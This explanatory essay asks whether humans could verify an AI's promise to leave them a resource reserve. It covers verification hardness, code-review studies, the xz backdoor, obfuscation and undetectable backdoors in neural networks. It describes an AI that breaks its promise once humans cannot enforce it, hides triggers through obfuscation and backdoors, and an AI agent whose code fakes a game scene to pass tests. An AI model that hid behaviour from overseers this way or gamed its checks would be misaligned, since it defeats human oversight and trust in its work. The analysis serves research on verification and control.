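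A million clean tests put the failure rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all million tests less than 5% of the time, not that the program has a 95% chance of being honest.

A program that fails on one input in ten million will pass a million random tests about 90% of the time. If a single 64-bit value triggers the failure, a trillion random tests have only about one chance in 18 million of hitting it.

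Random testing is much stronger than some of the impossibility arguments suggest. Yao claims that verification remains coNP-complete when the reader tolerates a small error rate, and that no sufficiently complex system can reach the rate society will demand of powerful AI, one failure in a billion. But the theorem applies only when the tolerated rate is smaller than the smallest possible non-zero rate. For n-bit inputs drawn uniformly, that means less than one failing input in 2^n, so the reader tolerates no failures. Three billion random tests without a failure would support a bound of one in a billion however complex the program was, and would take 35 days at a thousand tests a second.

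Whether an error rate of one in a billion is acceptable depends on how often the program acts. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second at that rate would fail about every 11.6 days. A low error rate offers little protection if a single failure means losing the reserve permanently.

A worse problem is that the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Someone who knows a trigger can supply it deliberately, even if it almost never occurs by chance. The trigger might also be a situation that the tester cannot stage convincingly. The promise to leave humans a tenth matters most once humans can no longer enforce it, and an AI could treat good evidence that this has happened as its trigger. Passing millions of tests before then would be very weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

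### Hardness results for neural networks

The programs so far have been circuits and short pieces of code, but a modern AI's behaviour depends mostly on a neural network. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a network as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a function to the results. In a ReLU network, that function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. One example in the notes uses three ReLU units to compute the larger of two numbers, x and y, by adding y to x − y, or to zero if x − y is negative.

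Each unit is either "on", passing its number along, or "off", giving zero. Once a checker fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can check linear conditions quickly. Three units have at most 8 on-off patterns, but 300 units could have 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is hard in the worst case. In their model, information passes through the network once, from input to output, and a property is a set of linear conditions on the input and output. Finding an input that violates such a property is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as it is for circuits.

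Transformers can be harder still to check. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type in which each position in the text attends only to the position with the highest score. (Commercial language models use softmax attention, which averages over many positions with different weights.) Such a transformer accepts or rejects texts of any length. Deciding whether it accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the input size N. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in less than doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^N).

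If "accept" stands for "break the promise", this is the same question the reader faces. The question is so hard because a fairly small transformer of this type can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the size of the transformer. At N = 9, that number already exceeds 10^154. The transformer can be built to accept only after counting that far, so the shortest text that makes it break the promise may be far too long for anyone to write down.

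Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems in this section. CliqueBot accepts only exact copies, which a reader can check with a simple file comparison. Relaxing that rule to accept any program that behaves identically would require the reader to solve this much harder problem for transformers of this type.

Bergsträßer and colleagues state their upper bounds for weights that can be any fractions, and show that the results also hold for fixed-precision numbers if the machine adds them in a fixed order. They also cite work showing that limits on what these simplified models can express extend to fixed-precision softmax transformers. For a human reader, the most important assumption is that the text can be of unlimited length. A deployed system that accepts at most a fixed number of words cannot receive a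 text of 10^154 symbols. With such a cap, a violation is again an input that somebody could write down and run, and the question returns to coNP, which is still hard but much less so.

Removing the limits makes the problem undecidable again. Großmann reports a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no method can decide non-trivial alignment properties for every system with a Turing-complete architecture. The proof applies to softmax transformers only when they are idealised by removing some limit of real machines, such as fixed numerical precision or a finite scratchpad.

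### What current verifiers attempt

Developers of software for verifying neural networks compare their tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, in which 13 tools faced 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so the scoring strongly favours tools that give no answer when they cannot reach a reliable one.

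The leading tools avoid checking every on-off pattern by starting with a range of possible inputs and calculating, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each unit's value. If the final range lies within what the property allows, the property holds for every input in the starting range. If the final range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. When the starting range is narrow, most units stay on or stay off throughout it and need no splitting. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way. It came first in 2026 and also in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools.

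The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | About 4,000 | 30 |
| Acas Xu | Helps aircraft avoid collisions | About 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generates images of an obstacle at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
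| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems people proposed, so a large network on the list is not evidence that any tool solved it. A language model with 100 billion weights is over 700 times as large as VGGNet16 and over a million times as large as the transformers in the ViT benchmark. The benchmark deliberately uses small transformers because transformers are so difficult to verify. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

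The properties are also much narrower than a promise. For each image in the ViT benchmark, the tool has 100 seconds to prove that changing every input value by at most 1/255 cannot change the classification. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only one pixel. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they are all close to one image, so it gives no assurance about the next image.

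Bollig explains that verifiers often settle for properties like these because they need a specification, an exact statement of what to prove. Nobody can state exactly which images show a dog, and if somebody could, there would be little need for the network. A promise to leave a reserve alone is easier to specify, but the specification would have to cover everything the AI does over a long period.

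Even a correct proof may not describe what happens when a machine runs the program. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the software and the order of operations. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for judging verifiers' answers in 2026 because the previous rules allowed two tools to give contradictory answers and both count as correct. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it exactly violates the property when run on a fixed version of the reference software. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details. Some tools handle part of the problem. PyRAT, for example, accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. A reader checking an AI's commitment would need a proof that holds for the rounded arithmetic of whatever machine the AI uses.

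### Proof budgets

Readers that rely on proofs face limits of their own. Critch gives FairBot a proof budget, k, and calls the result FairBot_k. It cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate. (He counts characters because a proof with only three lines could still have a line too long for any computer to store.)

If k is 10, no useful proof fits within the budget, so FairBot_10 defects even against a program whose only instruction is to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this account, FairBot_10 then earns 3 and its partner earns 0. When two copies of FairBot_10 meet, both defect and earn 1 each, although with larger budgets they would have earned 2 each. In both cases the partner's code is clear, and mutual cooperation fails only because the reader's budget is too small for the proof.

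Critch and colleagues estimate the length of a full formal proof that a one-line program always defects. They suggest that a hardworking undergraduate could probably write out the proof, and that it should not need more than a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages. This upper limit is deliberately loose, but it shows how much longer a formal proof can be than the program it describes.

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if their budget is large enough. Löb's theorem gave this result for unlimited searches, and Critch proves a version for limited ones. Let p(k) stand for "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let □_k p(k) stand for "p(k) has a proof of at most k characters".

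1. FairBot_k cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its budget. The proof system can verify this from the code, so it proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for every k.
2. The bounded theorem states that if the system proves this for every k, then there is some threshold above which it also proves p(k) itself.
3. So every FairBot_k with a budget above the threshold cooperates with its copy.

The threshold exists because the budget, k, grows far faster than the required proof and eventually exceeds its length. A single general argument covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular budget requires writing that number in the proof, which takes about log k characters. Even a budget of 10^100 characters takes only 333 binary digits to write. The theorem assumes a limit on how much longer a proof becomes when the system encodes it and reasons about it. Critch expects this growth to be proportional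 to the proof's length in practical systems, which is well within that limit. He proves that the threshold exists but does not calculate it.

The result extends to pairs of different programs with different budgets, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof. Each reader then needs an extra allowance for the length of the other program's code. Under the same assumption, this allowance must grow somewhat faster than linearly with that length. The allowance is small for programs a few lines long, but a network with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes 1.6 trillion bits to describe, so its reader would need an enormous allowance.

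The budget k limits the length of a proof but not the time needed to find it, which can be far greater. Critch and colleagues describe the simplest search, which tries every possible string in alphabetical order and takes exponential time. If proofs use an alphabet of 64 symbols, trying every string of just 11 characters at a billion a second would take over 2,300 years, so a billion-character budget would be useless to a reader who searched this way.

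Better search methods avoid most of this work. The theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs examine candidate proofs, so their designers can put the right proof at the top of the list. Both programs then find it and cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs could reach cooperation on an ordinary home computer using existing proof software, but leave this as an open problem. They also note that a search tailored to one type of partner is faster but works less well with unfamiliar ones.

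A human reader with a limited budget would struggle to find a proof unaided. If the AI supplies one, the human only has to check it, which may take far less work, provided that a short enough proof exists.

### Hard problems and honest partners

Hardness results describe the hardest programs to check at a given size, which a reader may never encounter. Checking a logical formula is hard in the worst case, yet chip designers routinely use software that solves very large formulas. Katz and colleagues presented their hardness proof together with Reluplex, a working verifier that even Yao says has shown promise on specific, bounded problems. The competition's results understate how well verifiers do on typical problems, because its ViT and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude the cases that a simple method could already prove.

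Yao replies that average difficulty is irrelevant for advanced AI because a capable system pursuing the wrong objective will search for edge cases and exploit them, which makes every deployment a worst case. This is a good reason to require that a promise hold on every input, and it counts against relying on random tests. But the argument is about the inputs on which a given program behaves worst, while the hardness results are about which programs are hardest for a reader to check. For example, a program that has no way to touch the reserve has no edge cases to exploit.

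A reader who rejects every unproved program is not harmed when a cheat submits one that is hard to check. The hardness results matter more when the AI is honest but its program is hard to check, because the reader then rejects a good partner.

An honest AI partner would want to make itself easier to verify, and developers can already make networks easier to verify on a small scale. One of the two transformers in the ViT benchmark was trained with an extra term that favours the narrow ranges verifiers need. Nobody has shown that this works for anything like a large language model. An honest AI whose abilities depend on billions of trained weights may have no simpler version of itself to offer.

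Checking a narrow promise may not require checking the whole AI. For example, if all the AI's spending goes through a single short routine, the effort needed to check a promise about spending depends on the size of that routine and the barriers around it, regardless of how many weights the AI has.

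## How well people find hidden behaviour in ordinary source code

Humans would have their best chance of checking an AI's promise if the promise depended on a short routine in ordinary source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Many companies also use code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into the product. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice flaws that the researchers already knew about. The results bear directly on premise 3, because a superintelligence need not share human limits on attention and reading speed.

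### Planted flaws in short programs

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. The change contained one security flaw, and the reviewers could see all the code they needed to spot it.

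Eighty participants got a version with an SQL injection flaw, in which a program pastes whatever a user types into a database command, so the user can alter the command. Fifty-two of them (65%) found it. The other 66 got a version that lets employees buy extra days of holiday but never checks that the number of days is positive, so an employee who enters a negative number receives money instead of paying it. Only 14 of them (21%) found this flaw. It takes no special knowledge to understand, but participants had to think of the attack themselves, whereas programmers learn about SQL injection from textbooks.

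Braz and colleagues then told the 80 participants who had missed the vulnerability that the change contained one, without saying what kind, and asked them to look again. Sixty still did not find it. The participants were volunteers whose only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, so people guarding something valuable might try harder.

Reviewers can miss security flaws even when they are paid and told to look for them. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, the organisers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

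The flaws in the holiday program imitate honest mistakes. In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, computer scientists at Berkeley, tested reviewers on a flaw of the kind a dishonest insider might plant. They added a bug to Pvote, a voting program that Yee had designed to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. They chose a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast some ballots and compare the totals.

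Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints Wagner's description of the conditions, which were very favourable to the reviewers. They knew that a particular stretch of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They also had an explanation of the design and a detailed written argument for the program's security. Yee and Wagner warned that they might lie, but promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer the reviewers could check independently. Wagner wrote the post as a puzzle for new readers and does not report how the original reviewers did. A human reading an AI's code would have a much harder task, because they would not know whether there was anything to find, let alone which 100 lines to search.

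In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) describe another voting software project, which they also turned into a course assignment at Rice University. They conclude that bugs are easy to introduce into such systems and hard to detect in an audit. David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the campaign group VotersUnite in an interview that he considered it practically impossible to review 10,000 lines, or perhaps even 1,500, and be certain that they contained no errors. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement. Verifying a promise also doesn't require ruling out every error, since a program can have many errors and still have no way to touch the reserve.

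### Authors who mean to mislead

Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a dishonest author can choose a flaw because it is hard to see. In the holiday experiment, the detection rate fell from 65% to 21% when a less familiar flaw replaced a familiar one, though neither was disguised. A dishonest author who knew these results would choose the less familiar flaw, and a very capable AI might predict which version of a program its human reviewers were most likely to approve. Even the Pvote bug is a mild case, because Wagner stresses that he and Yee added it as an afterthought to a program designed for clarity. The measured rates therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would find hidden behaviour in a program whose author planned the deception from the start.

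A reader checking a particular promise has one advantage over the participants, who were looking for accidental bugs that could be anywhere and do anything. Code that breaks a promise about the reserve has to reach the reserve somehow, so the reader can start from the few instructions that move resources and work backwards to everything that can trigger them. This might raise the detection rate considerably, though none of these experiments tested whether it does.

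### The xz Utils backdoor

In March 2024, a deliberately hidden backdoor came to light in two releases of xz Utils, which is included in most versions of Linux and is an open-source package for compressing files. The backdoor appeared to give outsiders a way into computers through ssh, the standard program for logging in remotely. The person who added the malicious files had permission to change the project's code, and was probably either the culprit or the victim of a serious break-in.

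Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor by accident. According to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor* (2024), he was running routine speed tests when he noticed that ssh logins that should have failed immediately were using a surprising amount of processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. At first he suspected that the problem affected only Debian's copy (Debian is one version of Linux). He described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

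Freund started from the slowness and errors the backdoor caused, not from its code. Without those side effects, he would have had nothing to investigate. He was also lucky to find it when few Linux distributions had adopted the affected releases, most of them only in pre-release versions.

Someone who read only the code of ssh would have missed the xz backdoor, because ssh does not use xz directly. Several distributions modify ssh in a way that loads xz indirectly. One essential part of the backdoor was in the packages that the project distributed but not in its public repository, where programmers normally read the code. Dill had warned that tampering with voting machines might similarly be absent from the software that inspectors receive. People also cannot verify a promise written in code if the computer runs something other than the code they read.

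This discovery shows that a backdoor can get into the official releases of widely used software whose source is public. The share of such backdoors that people find is unknown, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

### Reading speed and the volume of code

AI now writes much of the code that humans have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

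The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which they take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects. It is especially poor at detecting hidden behaviour, since developers don't reverse a change because of a flaw that has not yet caused visible trouble.

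The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. For "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many AI agents at once, the rate dropped below 30%. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis detected any AI-written pull requests, so AI may not be the only cause. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a human and an AI received no explicit review before they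 were closed.

These studies record whether somebody reviewed the code, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a planted flaw. Combining the results gives a rough estimate. If reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied noticed unfamiliar flaws as often as Braz and colleagues' participants did, and flaws were equally common in reviewed and unreviewed code, human review would have caught about 19% of these flaws before the drive to use AI and 14% afterwards. Most of the shortfall comes from flaws that reviewers miss in code they do read.

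*Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a program that looks right in tests but works in the wrong way. Bau examined entries to a contest in which AI agents translate NetHack, a dungeon game with 442,901 lines of code, into another programming language. The contest scores each translation by comparing its screens with the original's in 88 recorded games, half of them secret. In one of the public games, a pony bites a zombie and kills it.

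The leading entry, Xeophon, reproduces this scene exactly, but Bau discovered that it uses code specific to this situation. The program rolls the dice for damage, ignores the result, prints the expected message and deletes the zombie, which still has all its hit points. A rival entry, Lockwo, shows the same screens by calculating the fight properly. Xeophon scored almost perfectly on the public games but much worse on the secret ones.

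Bau saw an agent producing whatever passed the tests and found no intent to deceive. He thought any reviewer who saw the pony routine would reject it at once, but it was hard to find among the roughly 130,000 lines the agent had produced in five weeks. A routine that pays out the reserve only in situations resembling a test would be just as easy to overlook.

Lockwo's developer avoided the problem without reading more code. He made both the original game and the translation record hidden facts, such as hit points, after every keystroke, and built a tool that reports the first difference between the two records. Bau notes that this checks only the facts the developer chose to record. It also requires an original that behaves correctly, which humans checking a new AI's promise would not have.

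Experts have reviewed larger programs than Xeophon's. The computer scientist Matt Blaze worked with a team of about eight people who examined more than 800,000 lines of code for the Sequoia voting system in under two months. To cover every line once, each of them would have had to read at least 2,300 lines per working day, or nearly 300 an hour over eight hours.

A careful reader looking for deception would probably need to go more slowly. The following estimates for a program of a million lines assume that each reader can concentrate fully for four hours a day on 220 days a year, and that somebody reads each line once:

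| Reading speed | Total reading time | One reader | Fifty readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour | 2,500 hours | 2.8 years | 2.5 weeks |
| 200 lines an hour | 5,000 hours | 5.7 years | 5 weeks |
| 50 lines an hour | 20,000 hours | 23 years | 20 weeks |

A government or a large company could afford any of these, so reading speed alone would not stop them from reading a million-line program. But the table leaves out the work of understanding how distant parts affect each other, as ssh and xz did. A million lines make 10,000 blocks of 100 lines, or about 50 million pairs of blocks. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to establish which ones are related. At one minute per pair, this would take almost 950 reader-years, so a team would need software to rule out most of them.

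The program may also keep changing. Xeophon's agent produced about 3,500 lines on each active day, which would occupy more than four readers working at 200 lines an hour.

### More readers and shorter programs

Open-source programmers often argue that what one reader misses another will find, an idea known as Linus's law. If each reader independently has a chance *q* of finding a flaw, the chance that *n* readers all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At the 65% rate for the familiar flaw, three readers would have about a 95% chance of finding it between them. At the 21% rate for the unfamiliar flaw, it would take 13 readers to reach the same chance.

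Code readers have similar training and overlook similar things, so their errors are not independent. If one flaw in five is of a kind that no available reader would recognise, even a thousand readers will find at most 80% of flaws, and a dishonest author will choose flaws from the other 20%. In the research that Braz and colleagues survey, several studies found that more reviews and reviewers improve security, but one on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, contradicted them. A study of more than 3,000 open-source projects concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

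Reviewers also have to be looking for the right thing. Another study that Braz and colleagues cite found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws. Anyone could have read the public xz code, but a slow login led Freund to the backdoor. Openness then helped him compare the distributed package with the repository, and helped others join the analysis once he raised the alarm. But humans who have already handed over power in return for a promise may gain little from discovering the deception later.

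Extra readers are more useful for rejecting a program than for approving it. If one of them finds a flaw that lets the program violate its commitment, the others can usually confirm it quickly, as Bau could with the pony routine. If none of them finds anything, the program may have no such flaw, or they may all have missed the same one.

The other common reply is that humans can insist on short, plain code. Shortness alone is not enough. In the holiday experiment, the program was about 140 lines long, and 79% of the reviewers whose version lacked the check for negative numbers missed that simple flaw. But short code makes repeated checking practical. At 200 lines an hour, 13 people could each read a program of that length in under ten hours combined, whereas a million lines would take them about 74 reader-years.

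Plainness helps because a reader can refuse anything unclear. Participants in the experiments had to identify the flaw, but a human can reject an AI's offer simply because some of the code is hard to follow or has no obvious purpose. This follows the policy of refusing what one cannot decide, but uses a human judgement of clarity instead of a proof. Freund noted that the xz project's own tests did not use the supposed test files containing most of the malicious code. A strict rule against unexplained material would have excluded those files even if nobody had worked out what they did. The same rule excludes cryptographically obfuscated code, whose text reveals as little as possible about how it works.

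A plainness rule would also reject complicated programs with no hidden behaviour, and it would not catch flaws that look plain, like the missing check for a negative number. An AI that runs on trained weights could not meet the rule as a whole, but a small separate program that carries out its promise might.

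## Programs and networks built to hide what they do

An AI that wanted to deceive its readers could obfuscate its code, making it hard to read without changing how the program behaves.

If a program takes the reserve on one particular input, its author can store that input, the trigger, in scrambled form, as websites do with passwords. The program then scrambles each input it receives and compares the result with the stored version. The scrambling uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If the trigger is too long to guess, no reader will find it. But the reader can still see that the program takes the reserve when the two match, which is reason enough to refuse the deal. To deceive this reader, the author also has to hide that a trigger exists.

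### The ideal of a virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, define an obfuscator as an efficient, randomised compiler. It turns a program P into a new program O(P) that meets two conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- Anything a reader can efficiently compute from the text of O(P), somebody could also efficiently compute by only querying P.

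They call the second condition the "virtual black box" property. It means that someone who has the obfuscated program's code can learn no more from it than from running the original program. If an AI could obfuscate its program this well, human readers could learn from the code only what they could learn from tests, and tests would almost certainly miss a long trigger.

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. The core of the proof uses three small programs and two long random numbers, *a* and *b*:

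1. The lock outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and outputs 0 on every other input.
2. The dummy outputs 0 on every input.
3. The tester takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose somebody has the tester and an unknown program that is either the lock or the dummy. If they can only send queries, they must guess *a* or *b* to tell which it is, and their chance of doing so is negligible. If they have the text of both programs, they can feed the unknown program's text to the tester, which outputs 1 for the lock and 0 for the dummy. No amount of obfuscation prevents this, because an obfuscated lock must still output *b* on input *a*. The text therefore always reveals something that queries do not.

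The full proof merges the pair into a single program, and extends the argument to circuits with inputs of a fixed size by assuming that one-way functions exist. It produces a family of programs. A reader can quickly reconstruct the source code of any program in the family from any efficient program that computes the same function, but someone limited to queries cannot predict even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The result still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, or if the obfuscated program only has to be right with high probability on each input.

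The proof depends on one program taking another's text as input, which also makes program equilibrium possible. But it does not guarantee that reading an AI's code will reveal a trigger. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their unobfuscatable programs are somewhat contrived. Like Rice's theorem, the theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but a dishonest AI needs only one program that it can hide.

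Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, showed that obfuscation also fails for much less contrived programs, including many standard encryption and signature algorithms. Their result assumes that a weaker kind of obfuscation is possible, and it covers readers who may have extra information besides the obfuscated text.

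### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also introduced that weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input. If one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing at identifying which one it was.

Suppose one program leaves the reserve alone because it contains no instruction to take it, and another contains the instruction behind a condition that no input satisfies. Both keep the promise. A reader of the plain code could approve the first program at once because the instruction is missing. After obfuscation, the reader cannot tell which of the two programs they have, so they can no longer approve the first one on that basis.

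Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) applies only to programs that behave identically, so its definition does not directly cover an honest program and one that breaks its promise on a trigger. With one-way functions, a programmer can write a trigger condition that some input satisfies but that no efficient reader can distinguish from one that no input satisfies. A program whose trigger can never be satisfied behaves exactly like the honest program, so iO makes the obfuscated versions of those two indistinguishable. Because efficient readers cannot tell a real trigger from an unsatisfiable one, iO can hide the real trigger too. The definition only compares obfuscated programs with each other, so it does not guarantee that an obfuscated program looks like an ordinary one.

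For years it was unclear whether iO was possible. As Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, recount, every earlier construction relied on some new assumption that its designers had introduced for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these. Jain and colleagues proved that iO for all circuits of practical size follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

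- **SXDH.** In each of two algebraic groups linked by a special map, somebody who sees *g^x* and *g^y* cannot tell *g^(xy)* from a random element.
- **Learning with errors (LWE).** If somebody adds a small random error to the answer of every equation in a large linear system, the answers look random.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields.** The answers also look random if only a small share of them contain errors, but those errors can be of any size.
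- **Local pseudorandom generators.** Some function stretches a short random string into a substantially longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

The theorem assumes these problems are hard even for attackers with somewhat more than the usual amount of time. Nobody has proved any of the four assumptions, and all of them would be false if P equalled NP. A large quantum computer would break SXDH. This proof of security would then no longer apply, but that alone would not give anyone a way to read the obfuscated programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) says that cryptographers believe iO exists, but that the known constructions are still far too inefficient for practical use.

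Unlike the human limits on attention and reading speed, obfuscation works against every efficient reader, even a superintelligent one, if the assumptions hold. An AI that received an obfuscated program from another AI could not check it any better than a human could, unless it had found an algorithm that solves the underlying problems efficiently. A superintelligence might find one, but that possibility is not enough to support the claim that AIs can read each other's promises.

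### Backdoors in trained networks

People often rely on networks that someone else trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The bank can test the network's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

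Goldwasser and colleagues define such a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure. A dishonest procedure produces a network and a key, and whoever has the key can change any input slightly so that the network gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest procedure's networks from the honest one's. They prove quite different results for tests with only black-box access to the network and tests with white-box access.

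The dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any network that a tester with only black-box access cannot detect. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. Even after seeing examples of triggered inputs, the tester still cannot produce a new one. However, this method does not hide the backdoor from a reader who inspects the network's weights.

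The white-box result covers a few particular types of network. In Random Fourier Features, the first stage of the network calculates randomly chosen features of the input, and training affects only what comes after. The dishonest trainer runs this method on the correct data and tampers only with the random choices. The bank can inspect the finished weights, the training data and the random numbers and not be able to tell that anything is wrong. This holds if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The paper proves a similar result for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random features, assuming the hardness of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a hidden pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

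The white-box result severely limits readers who approve only what they can prove. Suppose an efficient verifier reads nothing but the network and never approves one with a backdoor. If it approved even 10% of honest networks from the same procedure, its approvals would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore reject practically every honest network of that type, so a reader who relies on it can make almost no deals.

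Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine how much the key adds to what an outsider could do without it. For the Random Fourier Features construction it adds nothing, since an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more effectively than the trainer's do. Such a network would be a poor guarantee of any promise, mainly because outsiders can fool it without the key.

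### Networks with more layers

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, obtain white-box undetectability for a much wider range of networks by assuming that honest developers train a network by any method they like and then obfuscate it before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. Under that assumption, if iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect from the architecture and weights. The paper extends the idea to language models, with a further assumption about techniques for hiding messages in text.

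Kalavasis and colleagues note that a reader with the code can easily spot a simple backdoor in an unobfuscated network. They also think white-box undetectability is unlikely to be possible for arbitrary training procedures. Their theorem therefore depends on honest developers customarily obfuscating their networks, as well as on cryptography. If honest developers released their networks unobfuscated, an obfuscated one would stand out, and a reader could refuse it.

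The backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe do not require anyone to obfuscate anything. They apply to networks with many layers that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses *n* input values to *m* values by means of a random matrix, which training leaves unchanged.
- In the remaining layers, small changes to what goes in cannot cause very large changes in what comes out, or the reverse.
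- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in an ordinary digital image.

A dishonest trainer can choose the random matrix in a way that gives them a secret list of numbers. Adding this list to any input produces a different input for which the network gives almost the same output. For example, the trainer of a network that monitors the reserve might be able to construct two quite different records that produce almost the same output. Nobody without the list can efficiently find any such pair, under assumptions closely related to those behind the newest encryption standards.

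The backdoor is statistically undetectable: even a reader with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish networks that have it from networks that don't. The best possible test beats guessing by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where *n* is the size of the first layer's input and *m* the size of its output. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this bound is about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only for networks that compress their inputs heavily.

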